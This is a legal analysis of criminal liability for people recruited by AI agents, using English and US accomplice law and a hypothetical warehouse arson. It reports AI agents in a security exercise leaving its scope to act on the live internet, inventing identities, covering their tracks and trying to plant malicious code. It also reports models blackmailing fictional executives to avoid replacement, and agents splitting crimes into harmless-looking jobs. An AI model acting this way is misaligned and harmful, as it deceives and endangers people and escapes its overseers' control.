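# Criminal responsibility of people manipulated or recruited into acting for an AI

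## People who act for an AI, and the questions a court must answer about them

An AI system can plan a crime and get people to carry out parts of it. It can pay them, lie to them, win their affection, frighten them, or put an instruction on their work schedule. Courts in England and the United States cannot convict the AI, so prosecutors are left with the people who carried out the parts. Some of them will have known exactly what they were doing, some will have had no idea, and many will fall in between. The in-between cases raise most of the legal difficulties.

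The most relevant systems here are AI agents, which are programs, usually built on a large language model, that pursue a goal someone gives them over many steps with little supervision. They can send messages, fill in forms and spend money along the way. The person or company that sets the agent to work is its user. Anyone who carries out part of the agent's plan, knowingly or not, is a recruit. Hardly any of the law that applies to recruits mentions AI. It is the ordinary law on people who commit crimes together, which judges developed over centuries in cases about robbers, poachers and lookouts. English and American law share much of it. American criminal law is mostly state law, with some federal law, and many states have borrowed from the Model Penal Code, a model statute published in 1962 by the American Law Institute, a private body of judges and lawyers.

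### How an AI comes to act through people

The simplest way for an AI agent to get a person to act for it is to pay them. Krook (2026), in the legal paper *The AI Criminal Mastermind*, points out that an agent with a login and a payment card can hire a stranger through an ordinary freelance site, send instructions by message and pay at the end. The agent can then have someone drive, handle objects or watch a place without needing a robot. YeckehZaare (2026), in *Measuring Proof Burden in Public Bounty Listings*, studied 779 task listings on RentAHuman, a marketplace advertised as a place for AI agents to hire people, and found that 48.5% called for action in the physical world, though humans as well as bots post jobs there.

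An agent can also pose as one or more people. The clearest example comes from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced AI models. In July 2026 AISI was running a cybersecurity exercise in which agents built on seven models tried to solve a challenge on simulated networks. In 10 of the 122 runs, according to AISI's *Incident Report* of August 2026, an agent went beyond the exercise and acted on the live internet against real people and organisations. AISI counted 19 such actions, 17 by Anthropic's Mythos 5 and two by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol.

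In the most serious sequence, an agent tried to get malicious code into an open-source software project. It researched the project's maintainers, the people who decide which changes go in, then invented several online identities and used them to press one maintainer to approve the code. When somebody challenged the proposal in public, the agent edited its earlier activity to look harmless. The maintainer refused to approve the code. The agent also sent messages and files to real people, some of which were meant to get the recipients or their AI coding tools to run harmful code.

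The conditions were unusual because AISI had given the agents open internet access and switched off the filters developers use to block misuse. Mistakes in some task prompts led the agent to treat the challenge as unsolvable within the rules, but it behaved the same way in some runs with correct instructions. AISI does not yet know when the agent was treating its targets as real and when it was treating them as characters in a fictional test. It found no resulting harm. AISI declined interview requests from Scientific American, and when it published, it was still settling the scope of an outside review by METR, an independent evaluation group. The account therefore rests on AISI's own reading of its logs, and ten laboratory runs are weak evidence of how often an agent in ordinary use would do the same.

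The maintainer is the interesting figure for criminal law. Nobody had told the agent to deceive anyone, and no human was behind the fake identities. If the maintainer had given in, a real person would have carried out the decisive act in an attack without knowing that an attack was under way.

Manipulating someone through affection takes longer. A companion chatbot plays a friend or lover for as long as the person keeps typing. One such chatbot encouraged Jaswant Singh Chail before his 2021 attempt to kill Queen Elizabeth II at Windsor Castle. However, Help Net Security's *The AI criminal mastermind is already hiring on gig platforms* reports that the sentencing judge noted he already intended to kill.

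There is less evidence on threats outside the laboratory. The Law Commission's *AI and the Law* (2025), a discussion paper from the body that reviews the law of England and Wales, describes a developer's test of 16 models in a simulated company. Some of the models blackmailed fictional executives when the models faced replacement or a change of goals, sometimes after express instructions not to. Outside the laboratory, Schneier's *Malicious AI* (2026) relays the account of a software maintainer who rejected an agent's code and then found that the agent had published a personal attack on him. He took it as an attempt to shame him into accepting the code. A commenter on Schneier's site objected that nobody can call the agent autonomous without seeing its prompt. The objection is fair and will come up in every case of this kind. Investigators have to rule out a human who told the machine to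 recruit someone before anyone can say that the machine did so itself.

Employers already use software to assign shifts, routes and tasks. Employees have an ordinary reason to follow its instructions, so it can direct them without charm or threats.

A web search in October 2026 found no prosecution of anyone hired by an autonomous AI agent. A court would apply familiar rules, but lawyers have to work out how those rules apply to recruits by analogy with cases about human planners.

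### What the prosecution has to prove

Most crimes require both a criminal act (*actus reus*) and a guilty mind (*mens rea*). The act is something the law forbids or, occasionally, a failure to do something it requires. The guilty mind is the state of mind that the offence requires, such as intention, knowledge or recklessness, which roughly means seeing a risk and taking it without good reason. A courier who delivers a poisoned cake, believing it is an ordinary cake, has done something deadly but has no guilty mind. Strict liability offences are exceptions that require only the act. Just Security's *Artificial Guilt?*, a guide for American practitioners, explains that most ordinary criminal statutes in the United States require the defendant to have acted "knowingly". This means the defendant was aware of the facts that made the conduct criminal, even if they didn't know it was against the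 law.

When several people take part in an offence, each is either a principal offender, who commits it, or an accessory, who helps or encourages the principal offender and is guilty of the same offence. In *R v Jogee*, the leading UK Supreme Court judgment on accessories, Lords Hughes and Toulson (2016) wrote that the perpetrator is the principal "even if his role may be subordinate to that of others". Someone who is paid to set a fire and sets it is therefore the principal offender, and the person who planned it from another country is an accessory. An English court may try and punish both in the same way under the Accessories and Abettors Act 1861. Prosecutors do not have to show that the accessory's help changed the outcome.

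Prosecutors must show what the accessory knew. In a case described in *Jogee*, a builder illegally sold a house for £250 above the maximum price. He had taken the extra money in advance, without the knowledge of two partners in the law firm that handled the sale. Magistrates convicted the partners of aiding the offence, but a higher court quashed the convictions because they did not know the facts that made the sale a crime. An accessory in England must know the facts that make the act a crime and intend to help or encourage it, but need not care whether it happens. An arms dealer, for example, may intend to equip a buyer for crime and take no interest in what the buyer then does. American law usually requires more. According to Just Security, an accessory under federal law must act with the purpose of seeing the crime succeed, and knowledge alone is not enough. A recruit who took the money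 and did not care whether the crime happened may therefore be harder to convict in an American court than in an English one.

An accessory is guilty of someone else's offence, so there has to be one, or at least a criminal act by someone else. Lawyers call this derivative liability. With human gangs it seldom causes trouble, because, as the Crown Prosecution Service's *Secondary Liability* tells prosecutors in England and Wales, every offence has at least one principal offender, even if nobody can work out which of the gang it was. The courier with the poisoned cake belongs to a different category again. Because he lacks a guilty mind, he is an innocent agent, and a court will treat the poisoner who sent him as the principal offender. (The word "agent" is unlucky here. An innocent agent is always a person, and has nothing to do with AI agents as such.)

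Inchoate offences are complete before any harm occurs. The main ones are attempt, conspiracy (an agreement to commit a crime) and solicitation (asking someone else to commit one). In English law, the Serious Crime Act 2007 replaced general solicitation with offences of encouraging or assisting crime. A man whom police stop at a warehouse gate with matches in his pocket may be guilty of attempted arson if he got far enough, or of conspiracy if he had agreed the plan with somebody. Recruits will often face charges for these offences, because plans fail and because they may have helped no one whom the law can treat as an offender.

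A person can also escape conviction in two different ways, which people outside the law tend to confuse. The first is to lack the guilty mind, as the solicitors in the house sale did, so that the prosecution fails to prove the offence. The second is to have an excuse, such as duress. Someone who opens a safe because a robber is holding his daughter has the guilty mind, since he knows what he is doing and means to do it, but the court may acquit him because of the pressure he was under. The excuse applies only to him, and a colleague who helped with the safe without being threatened cannot rely on it. A recruit who tells the police "the AI made me do it" might mean that he lacked the guilty mind or that he had an excuse, and these are separate questions.

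### Why the AI is not a defendant

Krook argues that a court cannot treat an AI as an accessory, however closely its messages resemble a human accomplice's, because it has no legal personality, cannot "act" in the legal sense, and has no mind that could be guilty. The first reason is the most important. The Law Commission states that AI systems have no separate legal personality, so nobody can sue or prosecute them. It adds that where an offence requires knowledge, the court must look for that knowledge in a person, not in the system.

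Courts convict companies, which have no body or brain, so an AI's lack of both does not by itself rule out convicting it. The United States Supreme Court accepted in 1909 that a company can commit a crime, in a case about illegal railway rebates. But a company is a legal person, and courts generally attribute to it what some human in the company knew or intended. If an AI agent arranged a fire on its own, a court would have no such human's knowledge or intent to attribute to it. A legislature could make AI systems legal persons, and the Law Commission has discussed this as a "perhaps radical" option without proposing it. Legal Futures' *Law Commission raises “radical” option of granting AI legal personality* reports the commission's warning that the law would then also need some way to impose a sanction on the system. Krook rejects the idea for much the same reason. An operator can copy an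 agent, or restart it under a new account, faster than any authority can act against it.

If the AI cannot be guilty and no person is, there is a responsibility gap, meaning a harm for which nobody can properly be held responsible. Krook describes a user who tells an agent to make lots of money and later finds that it has set up a pyramid scheme. He argues that the user and the developer both lack intent, so only the hired workers can be liable, and only if they knew about the scheme. He calls this unjust to the victims. But many offences require only recklessness, and a user who ignored clear signs of trouble is more likely to be liable for those than one who saw none. The Law Commission is less worried about gaps in general. It notes that people and companies already cause harm for which no one is criminally liable, and asks whether a particular gap is unsatisfactory given what criminal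 liability is for. Either way, the recruits come under pressure, because the police can find them and because it is hard for anyone to accept that nobody will be held responsible for a death.

### The warehouse fire

In a hypothetical case, the owner of a storage company tells an AI agent to win a large contract and gives it a budget and access to the company's accounts. He says nothing about breaking the law. The agent arranges a fire at the rival bidder's warehouse, and a night guard dies.

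Seven people did something that helped:

- Ana photographed the warehouse gate for $25.
- Ben carried a sealed parcel to an address and asked nothing about it.
- Cara, an employee at the warehouse, switched off an alarm because the scheduling software told her to.
- Dev handed over a key after the agent threatened him.
- Eli, who was devoted to a chatbot companion, set one fire.
- Finn set another, for money. He and Eli have never met.
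- Gita lent the agent an online account, with which the agent itself broke into the security cameras.

The case is designed so that the owner did not order the fire. If he had, he would be an ordinary criminal using an unusual tool, and the court could judge everyone else by their part in his crime. Instead, only the AI could have known the whole plan, and the law does not recognise it as having a mind. Each of the seven people knew only part of the plan. Eli and Finn are the easiest to classify because each set a fire himself. Gita's position may be the strangest, because she helped with something that would have been a crime if a person, rather than the AI, had done it.

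Whether convicting Finn would do anything about an agent that can hire another Finn the same afternoon is a question for legislators, and his guilt does not depend on the answer. A court trying the seven would take its own questions in roughly this order, because nobody needs an excuse for an offence that he or she did not commit:

1. Who committed the offence? Somebody has to have done each criminal act, and the court must decide whether the others helped that person, were innocent agents, or helped only a machine.
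2. What did each of them know, or suspect and choose not to find out, at the time?
3. Did any of them agree with another human being to commit a crime, or only with a program?
4. Does the way the agent recruited them give any of them a defence? Eli may point to what the chatbot led him to believe, Dev to the threat, and Cara to an instruction at work. If the police had been running the agent, there would also be entrapment, the inducement of a crime by the state.
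5. For anyone still guilty, which charge fits what that person did and knew, and what sentence should follow?

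## Who committed the offence when an AI made the plan

Finn set fire to a warehouse because an AI agent paid him to. Gita lent the same agent an online account, and the agent used it to break into the security cameras. Finn did the criminal act himself, so his guilt is the same whether a person or a program planned it. In Gita's case the program carried out the break-in, so she may have a defence she would not have had if she had helped a human hacker.

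### When a person does the criminal act

If Finn knew he was burning somebody else's building, he committed arson, whether the idea came from a rival businessman, a chatbot or himself. The prosecution does not have to prove anything about its source. Courts regularly convict people whose instigators have died, fled or never been identified.

Sheppard (2026), in *Who's guilty when AI helps kill?*, discusses the 2025 mass shooting at Florida State University, in which two people died. Earlier that day the gunman had asked ChatGPT when the student union was busiest and how to use his gun. Florida's attorney general has opened a criminal investigation and is considering charges against OpenAI or its developers. Sheppard, who works in criminal defence in California, expects *People v Lauria* (1967) to be an obstacle to such charges. Lauria knew that some customers of his telephone answering service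 were prostitutes, but the court held that knowingly helping them was not a crime, because he neither intended to further the offence nor had a stake in it. Sheppard argues that software has no intent and that its makers could rely on the same defence as Lauria. Her argument concerns only OpenAI and its software, and gives the gunman no defence.

An English court could treat a human who sent the kind of messages chatbots have sent as an accessory to the resulting offence. Krook cites *R v Giannetto* (1997), which gives the example of a husband who hears that someone intends to kill his wife and replies "oh goody". That is enough encouragement to make him an accessory to her murder. When a chatbot gives the encouragement, it does not count as an accessory, but the person who commits the offence is still the principal offender.

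Finn's guilt also makes it possible to convict other people. Suppose the agent passed Ana's photographs of the gate to Finn so that he could find his way in. Because Finn committed arson, Ana is an accessory to it if she knew enough about the plan, even though they never met and were connected only through a program. The same goes for Dev, who handed over a key, although he may have an excuse. An agent that hires a human for the criminal step therefore creates a fairly ordinary case. Prosecutors have more trouble when the agent needs people only for the preparations.

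### When the person who acts is innocent

Krook recounts a sixteenth-century English case, *Saunders and Archer*, that resembles the example of the courier with the poisoned cake. Saunders gave his wife a poisoned apple. She ate some of it and gave the rest to their child, who died. The court convicted Saunders of murdering the child because his wife was an innocent agent, and the law treated her act as his. Archer, who had advised Saunders on the poisoning, was not an accessory to the child's murder because he had agreed only to the wife's murder.

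The leading modern case is *Cogan and Leak*, and Krook gets part of it wrong. Leak persuaded his friend Cogan to have sex with Leak's wife, who did not consent, though Cogan believed she did. Krook writes that Cogan "was not charged", but according to Quimbee's case summary, *Regina v. Cogan and Leak*, the trial court convicted him of rape because his belief was unreasonable. Cogan won his appeal only because the House of Lords had just ruled that an honest belief in consent was a defence even if it was unreasonable, a rule Parliament has since changed. The digest *Regina v Cogan and Another* shows that the appeal judges upheld Leak's conviction. Krook says Leak was guilty as the principal offender, but he was convicted of aiding and abetting. The judges said Leak had persuaded Cogan "to use his body as the instrument for the necessary physical act".

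Cogan had to go through a rape trial, a conviction and an appeal before anyone treated him as innocent. An unwitting recruit may have to do the same, because the police will usually learn what he did before they find out that he knew nothing of the plan.

Innocent agency doesn't fit every offence. An employer may be to blame for the condition of a tractor, but he is not driving it when his employee is at the wheel. LawTeacher's *R v Millward* (2018) summarises a 1994 appeal about a trailer that came off a tractor because of a badly maintained tow-hitch, hit a car and killed a passenger. The employee who was driving did not know about the danger. PastPaperHero's *R v Millward* explains that the jury acquitted him of causing death by reckless driving, but the Court of Appeal upheld the conviction of his employer, Millward, as an accessory. Millward knew that the vehicle was unsafe and had procured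 the criminal act, meaning that he had brought it about. An accessory can therefore be guilty even though the person who did the act is not.

Saunders, Leak and Millward were each guilty even though an innocent person carried out the act. There may be no such guilty person in Cara's case. She switched off the warehouse alarm on an instruction from the scheduling software. If she suspected nothing, she has no guilty mind and a court must acquit her, whether or not it can find anyone else to blame. But the court cannot attribute her act to anyone else, since the owner of the storage company did not know about it. This does limited damage to the prosecution here, because Finn and Eli can still be prosecuted. Had the agent used only people like Cara, with one delivering solvent and another switching on a heater beside it, the guard would be dead and there might be nobody to convict. The pressure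 to blame recruits will be greatest in such a case, but the lack of another culprit is not evidence of what someone like Cara knew.

Section 25 of the German Criminal Code treats anyone who commits an offence "through another" as a perpetrator. To decide whether someone did so, German courts ask who controlled events, for example by deceit or pressure. They can convict the person in control as a perpetrator even when the person who acted is guilty too, whereas English innocent agency requires the person who acted to be innocent. In the Cat King case of 1988, manipulators convinced a credulous man that a demon would kill millions of people unless he killed a particular woman. He stabbed her, and she survived. Germany's Federal Court of Justice held him responsible for attempted murder, and held that the manipulators had committed the same crime through him. If a chatbot had told him the story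 instead, he would be no less responsible, but there would be no manipulators for the court to convict.

The Rome Statute, the treaty that established the International Criminal Court, contains a similar rule. Article 25(3)(a) covers a person who commits a crime through another person, whether or not that other person is criminally responsible. In *Modes of Liability for AI-Enabled Crimes in International Criminal Law*, Coco (2026) lists this among the ways humans may be responsible for atrocities involving AI. He distinguishes crimes that people commit with an AI, for which they remain responsible, from "hard AI crimes", where no person's wrongful act led to what the system did. The German and international rules both require a human who was in control. In the warehouse case only the agent had an overview, so neither rule would make anyone liable who is not already liable under English law.

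### When the AI does the act and a person helps

Suppose Gita knew that the agent meant to use her account to break into the cameras, and wanted it to succeed. If she didn't know, she is not guilty on any of the theories below. It also matters whether she thought she was dealing with a human hacker or knew it was an AI.

If a human had broken into the cameras, Gita would be an ordinary accessory. But the Computer Misuse Act 1990 makes unauthorised access an offence when "a person" is responsible for it, and an AI is not a person. Unless some human committed the offence, she has not helped anyone to commit it. English courts faced a similar problem in *Walters v Lunt* (1951), which the judges in *Regina v Cogan and Another* considered. Prosecutors charged the defendants with receiving articles from a seven-year-old, knowing the articles were stolen. The law then deemed a child under eight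 incapable of crime, so the articles were not stolen and nobody could be guilty of receiving them as stolen goods.

An AI is in much the same position as that child. Leak could not escape liability in this way because he had used Cogan to get what he wanted. That reasoning does not apply to Gita because, if anything, the agent used her. *Millward* is not a basis for convicting her either, because in that case a human was driving the tractor and the defendant had set him to work.

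If the owner of the storage company had ordered the break-in, Gita would be his accessory. Whether she is an accessory can therefore depend on what instructions a stranger gave the AI.

**The AI as her instrument.** A person who uses a machine to carry out a crime has committed it himself. This may be true even if he had no control over the machine. In *R v OFM* (2026), a man stood outside a parked car, leaned in and turned the key to warm it up. The car was in gear, and it lurched forward and killed a six-month-old child. The trial judge ruled that the man could not have been "driving" because he had no control over the car. The Court of Appeal held that a jury could find that he was driving when he started the engine, even though he had chosen to stand where he couldn't work the brake. The ruling concerns the meaning of one word in road traffic law and is only an analogy for AI, but it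 would help a case against a user who starts an agent that he cannot stop. It would help less against Gita, who neither started the agent nor gave it instructions.

*Accomplices, Principals and Causation*, a 1980 law article, argues that a person who instigates a crime can become a principal offender by causing the criminal act, even when somebody else performs it. English courts generally hold that an adult's free and informed choice breaks the chain of causation, which is an obstacle to this theory when the intermediary is human. An AI's output is not a choice of that kind. Its lack of legal personality, which otherwise helps Gita, helps the prosecution here. But lending someone an account only weakly causes what they do with it, particularly if they have already made their plan.

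The prosecution would do better to rely on the wording of section 1 of the Computer Misuse Act, which covers a person who causes a computer to perform any function, intending to enable unauthorised access and knowing that it is unauthorised. If Gita typed her password into a chat window with that intention, she arguably committed this offence herself. She would then be a principal offender, and the prosecution would not need derivative liability. This may be the neatest answer to her case, but it depends on how Parliament drafted one offence. If the agent had used her account to blackmail the warehouse manager, prosecutors would have no such wording to rely on.

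**Attempting to aid.** In English law, the Criminal Attempts Act 1981 excludes attempts to be an accessory. Under section 5.01(3) of the Model Penal Code, however, a person who tries to help another to commit a crime is guilty of an attempt, even if the other never commits it. This fits Gita well if she thought she was helping a human hacker. It probably doesn't if she knew she was helping an AI, because the section is written on the assumption that the other party is a person.

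**Facilitation.** Some American states have a lesser offence for people who knowingly make a crime easier without sharing its purpose. In New York, the helper need only believe she is probably aiding someone who intends a crime, but her help must go to "a person" with that intention and must in fact help that person commit a felony. Gita's help went to an AI, so she is not guilty of facilitation, whatever she believed.

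The *Serious Crime Act 2007* gives English prosecutors more options. Section 44 makes it an offence to do an act capable of encouraging or assisting a crime, intending to encourage or assist it. Section 45 covers someone who does such an act believing that the crime will happen and that the act will help. Section 46 extends this to someone who believes that one of several crimes will happen but doesn't know which. Under section 49, a person can be guilty of these offences even if nobody goes on to commit the crime.

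If Gita thought a human was going to break into the cameras, section 44 applies without much difficulty. If she knew it would be an AI, the prosecution has to show that she intended to assist "an act which would amount to the commission of that offence". Normally that would depend on whether whoever does the act has a guilty mind, and an AI has none. But under section 47(5)(a)(iii), it is enough that Gita would have had the necessary guilty mind if she had done the act herself, and she would have, since she knew that nobody had authorised the access.

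Parliament had human beings in mind when it passed this rule. The government's explanatory notes to the *Serious Crime Act 2007* give the example of a woman who encourages a man to have sex with someone she believes does not consent, when he reasonably believes that the person does. Her own guilty mind is enough to convict her. The notes also refer to "another person" doing the act. Gita's lawyer would rely on that, and would argue that section 44 requires help capable of assisting an *offence*, which an AI cannot commit.

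The prosecution can reply that the Act refers only to an "act", with no mention of another person, and that the notes are not law. Gita's account could have helped a human just as well as an AI, so lending it was capable of assisting an offence. The prosecution's reading seems stronger, but a court would have to be willing to apply a criminal statute to facts that Parliament never considered. The statute is also hard to apply. The Justice Committee's *Post-legislative scrutiny of Part 2 of SCA 2007* (2013) repeated the Court of Appeal's description of the offences as "tortuous". If the prosecution succeeds, Gita faces the same maximum sentence as someone convicted of the break-in, unless she can prove under section 50 that she acted reasonably. A security researcher who lent the account for an authorised test might be able to prove this.

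**American rules on causing a crime.** Under 18 U.S.C. section 2(b), a person is punishable as a principal offender if she wilfully causes an act that would be a federal offence if she or another person had performed it directly. The wording does not require the intermediary to be guilty, or even human. But the prosecution would have to show that Gita caused the break-in. Because she supplied only one of the things the agent needed, her lawyer would argue that she merely aided it, which comes under section 2(a) and requires an offence by someone else. Section 2(b) fits a user who sends an agent to break into a computer much better than it fits her.

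The Model Penal Code is less flexible. Under Section 2.06, someone is responsible for a crime if she causes "an innocent or irresponsible person" to carry it out or helps another person commit it. The Code defines a person as a human being or, where relevant, a company or association, so an AI does not count as one.

On the assumptions above, an English court could properly convict Gita, either of the computer offence itself or under section 44. It should not convict her as an accessory unless it finds a human principal offender. In the United States, much more depends on what she believed. If she thought the hacker was human, a state that follows the Code could convict her of an attempt. If she knew it was an AI, federal prosecutors would have to stretch the word "causes", and a state that follows the Code closely might have nothing to charge her with. This difference is hard to defend,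 because a helper who knows she is dealing with an AI is no less to blame than one who thinks it is human.

### Why a recruit is not the AI's agent

In commercial law, an agent is somebody who acts for another person with that person's authority, as an estate agent does for a seller. Krook uses this idea to describe an AI agent acting for its user. Finn took his instructions from the AI, but he was not its agent in this sense, because only a legal person can have an agent. Giannini's *United States Report on Traditional Criminal Law Categories and AI*, which covers American law up to April 2022, quotes an official comment on Louisiana's electronic transactions law. The comment describes a program as "a tool of that person" who employs it, and makes that person generally responsible for the results, but it leaves room for courts to reconsider if programs become autonomous.

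So if Finn was working for anyone, he was working for the storage company. That would not help him, because even a real agent who burns down a building on a client's instructions is guilty of arson. Nor would it usually make the company's owner guilty, since for serious crimes English law requires the owner to have a guilty mind of his own. The company itself may be at greater risk in an American federal court, which can convict a company of a crime that an employee or agent commits within the scope of the work and at least partly for the company's benefit. A prosecutor might argue that Finn was acting for the company when he burned its rival's warehouse. The company would reply that nobody with authority had hired him, and the court would have to decide whether a program can confer that authority.

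### Krook's count of who is liable

Krook uses five scenarios to show how wide the responsibility gap is, asking which of the user, the AI, the developer and the recruit would be liable in each.

| Scenario | User | AI | Developer | Recruit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| An agent with a lawful goal turns to crime | No | No | No | Depends on knowledge |
| The user orders the crime | Yes | No | Possibly, for criminal negligence | Depends on knowledge |
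| Nobody can identify the user | No | No | Unlikely | Depends on knowledge |
| A group of users instructs the agent | Depends on intent | No | Unlikely | Depends on knowledge |
| Several agents instruct one another | Depends on intent | No | Very unlikely | Depends on knowledge |

He counts 20 outcomes. In one the party is clearly liable, in ten liability depends on knowledge, intent or negligence, and in nine the party is not liable. These counts are correct only if "very unlikely" means not liable and "unlikely" means conditional, which he does not explain.

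The tally is a poor measure of the gap because it counts cells in his tables rather than crimes. Five of the eight plain "No" answers are for the AI, which is never liable. One of these is in the row where the user ordered the crime and is guilty, so there is no responsibility gap. Another "No" is for the user whom nobody can identify, which is a detection problem that police have with every anonymous criminal. The remaining two are for the user and the developer of an agent that turns to crime by itself. These two deserve attention, but "nine out of 20" makes the problem look larger and more precisely measured than it is.

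Some of the law behind the tables is also out of date. Krook relies on *Chan Wing-siu*, a 1985 decision, for the case of a user whose agent commits a more serious crime than he ordered. Under that decision, an accessory could be convicted of the further crime if he foresaw it as a possibility. *R v Jogee* corrected this in 2016, and foresight is now only evidence of intention. Krook therefore makes such a user look easier to convict than he is.

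He makes the opposite mistake about recruits. Citing a 2006 Law Commission report, he writes that people who help with a bank robbery are immune if the user calls it off, unless they encouraged the user. But under section 44 of the Serious Crime Act, in force since October 2008, a recruit who rents a van intending to help with a robbery can be guilty even if the robbery never happens. According to a passage quoted in *R v Sadique*, the offences in the Act were largely derived from the same report.

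Krook is more convincing about the user who gave a lawful instruction and had no reason to expect a crime. He marks that user "No" because the user had no intent, which is right for any offence that requires intent. But recklessness is enough for arson in England. If the owner of the storage company saw the agent offering strangers money for a night's work at his rival's warehouse, guessed what might happen and let it carry on, he would be at real risk of conviction. Gross negligence manslaughter does not require him to have noticed the risk, but the prosecution must prove that he owed the guard a duty of care, that there was a serious and obvious risk of death, and that his conduct was bad enough to be criminal. Krook thinks users will often be unable to foresee what their agents do, but he accepts that this excuse will weaken as the dangers become better known.

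Finn's involvement makes it harder to convict the owner over the guard's death. The agent hired Finn, but he chose freely to start the fire, and English courts will usually treat a choice like that, rather than someone else's earlier carelessness, as the cause of what follows. If the agent had started the fire itself, for example by overriding the heating controls, no such choice would have come between the owner's carelessness and the death, and the owner would be easier to convict. The owner's carelessness would still not make Gita an accessory to the break-in, because unauthorised access requires intention and knowledge, and the owner had neither.

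## What the person knew: divided tasks, suspicion and deliberate ignorance

Ana photographed a gate and Ben carried a parcel. Neither act is a crime, so any guilt depends on what they knew at the time, and the agent had told them very little.

### How dividing a plan keeps people ignorant

Task fragmentation means dividing a plan into jobs that each look harmless and giving them to different people. JURIST's *A Website Puts Human Labor Up for Rent*, a commentary by an Iranian lawyer, gives an invented example in which someone tells an AI agent to find out everything it can about a person's daily routine. The agent turns this into small jobs for strangers. One notes when the person leaves a building in the morning, another photographs an address the person visits in the afternoon, and a third writes down which car is parked outside another address at night. Together the answers would help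 a stalker or a killer, but only the first worker needs to know that the job concerns a person.

Human planners have long divided tasks in the same way. According to the commentary, software can write hundreds of these jobs in the time a person takes to write an email. That makes it easy to divide a task into smaller jobs, so that each worker learns less.

A prosecutor cannot make up for this by combining what the three workers knew. Some American federal courts have combined the knowledge of several employees to convict a company, but an individual is judged only on his or her own knowledge. Krook imagines an agent hiring people to buy fertiliser, buy a backpack, rent storage space, find out where a major sporting event is taking place and buy tickets for it. He is right that someone who did one of these jobs would have no idea that it was part of a terrorist plot. Someone who did three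 of them might suspect it, so a planner who wants ignorant recruits has to keep finding new ones.

In *Security Risks of AI Agents Hiring Humans*, Mehta and Deshkumar (2026) studied what agents and their users ask people to do. On 20 February 2026 they downloaded the 303 listings then public on RentAHuman. They found that programs had posted 99 of them (32.7%) through the site's software interface. Two coders separately read every listing and sorted the abusive ones into six classes.

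| Class of abuse | Listings | Typical job |
|---|---|---|
| Reconnaissance and verification | 12 | Photograph a place with location data attached, or phone an organisation and report back |
| Credential and account fraud | 8 | Open email or financial accounts for somebody else |
| Social media manipulation | 5 | Follow an account for $1, alongside hundreds of others |
| Referral and promotion fraud | 5 | Register on a cryptocurrency exchange through a referral link |
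| Identity proxy | 4 | Attend job interviews as another person |
| Help with login codes | 1 | Assist with a one-time passcode |

Somebody who attends interviews under another person's name knows that he is deceiving the employer, however little he knows about the client. By contrast, seven of the twelve reconnaissance jobs asked workers to phone a public library and confirm its opening hours, which is hard to call abuse. The coders seem to have counted these jobs because the same arrangement would work against any organisation. A worker who took such a job as part of a real attack could not tell it from the harmless version.

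Programmatic posting does not prove that an autonomous AI was doing the hiring. A person can write a script that posts jobs, or approve each one that an agent drafts. One account posted 20 listings with a median gap of 28 seconds between them, which points to automation but does not show who decided what to ask for. A bot can also be mistaken for a human user if it posts through an ordinary web browser. Workers can't tell either. The site's data listed the poster as "human" on 300 of the 303 listings, including all 99 that came through programmatic channels.

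Ana received $25, which was the median pay per worker across all listings, excluding two joke entries. The study's abstract wrongly gives this figure as the median for the abusive jobs. The median for reconnaissance jobs was $10. Her fee was normal for the site, so it should not have made her suspicious.

Mehta and Deshkumar also wrote seven simple screening rules for signs of abuse, such as requests to create accounts or to move the conversation to another app. The rules flagged 52 listings (17.2%), and the coders considered 51 of those abusive. However, the six classes contain only 35 listings (11.6%), and Mehta and Deshkumar do not explain the difference. The rules would probably work less well on new listings, because they were written after this set was labelled. The 17% is a rough guide to one website in one fortnight, and more than half of the listings dated from the site's launch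 week.

### How much an accessory must know

In *Jogee*, the UK Supreme Court required an accessory to know the facts that make the act a crime, but a recruit will rarely know its place, date and method. Earlier courts had to decide how much of that detail an accessory must know.

In *R v Bainbridge* (1959), the defendant had bought oxygen-cutting equipment for other men. Six weeks later, thieves used it to break into a bank. He said he had suspected that the men wanted it for something illegal, perhaps for breaking up stolen goods, but had not known about any bank. The Court of Criminal Appeal held that an accessory must know what type of crime the others have in mind, but need not know which bank they will rob or when. Suspecting some kind of illegality is not enough. The court upheld the conviction because the jury had been entitled to find that he knew a break-in was planned.

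The House of Lords relaxed this in *DPP for Northern Ireland v Maxwell* in 1978. Maxwell, a member of a loyalist paramilitary group, drove ahead of another car to guide it to a pub, where the men he was guiding threw in a bomb. He knew he was helping with an attack but said he had not known what form it would take. The judges upheld his convictions because the bombing was one of the crimes he had contemplated. JUSTICE's *R v Jogee (Appellant)*, a summary by a law reform charity, shows that the Supreme Court kept this rule.

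A prosecutor would stretch *Maxwell* too far by citing it against Ana on the ground that burglary, arson and vandalism are all crimes that a photograph of a gate might help someone commit. Maxwell knew that there would be an attack and was unsure only which kind, while Ana could at most have foreseen that there might be a crime of some kind. Foreseeing that a stranger might misuse a photograph is also very weak evidence of wanting to help him do it.

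In *Rosemond v United States* (2014), the United States Supreme Court considered when an accomplice must have known about a gun used in a crime. A small marijuana sale went wrong and one of the sellers fired a gun. Prosecutors could not prove who had fired it, so they argued that Rosemond had either fired it himself or aided a drug crime committed with a gun. The court held that to convict him of aiding the crime, prosecutors had to prove that he knew about the gun early enough to walk away. A jury may infer such knowledge if someone carried on after seeing the gun.

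Suppose the recipient opens Ben's parcel in front of him, and it is full of firelighters. Ben learns this only after delivering the parcel, so it cannot make him guilty of aiding a crime by that delivery. If he accepts a second job to the same address the next day, he has the advance knowledge he lacked the first time. Recruits who take several jobs from the same client will often be in this position, and prosecutors should ask what they had learned before each job.

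*Rosemond* also softens the American requirement that an accessory want the crime to succeed. The court said that someone who actively takes part in a scheme, knowing its full extent and character, intends it to happen. But it expressly left open whether the same is true of people who help only incidentally, such as a gun dealer who knows what a customer is planning and doesn't care. A person who sells one photograph for $25 looks more like the dealer than an active participant.

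### When suspicion counts as knowledge

Ben asked nothing about the parcel. If he had no suspicions, a jury can infer nothing from his silence, because couriers seldom ask what they are carrying. But he may have strongly suspected what was in it and avoided asking because he preferred not to know. Lawyers call this wilful blindness. Krook mentions it only briefly, noting that a "don't ask questions" approach might supply the guilty mind. The American and English tests for wilful blindness differ in ways that could decide Ben's case.

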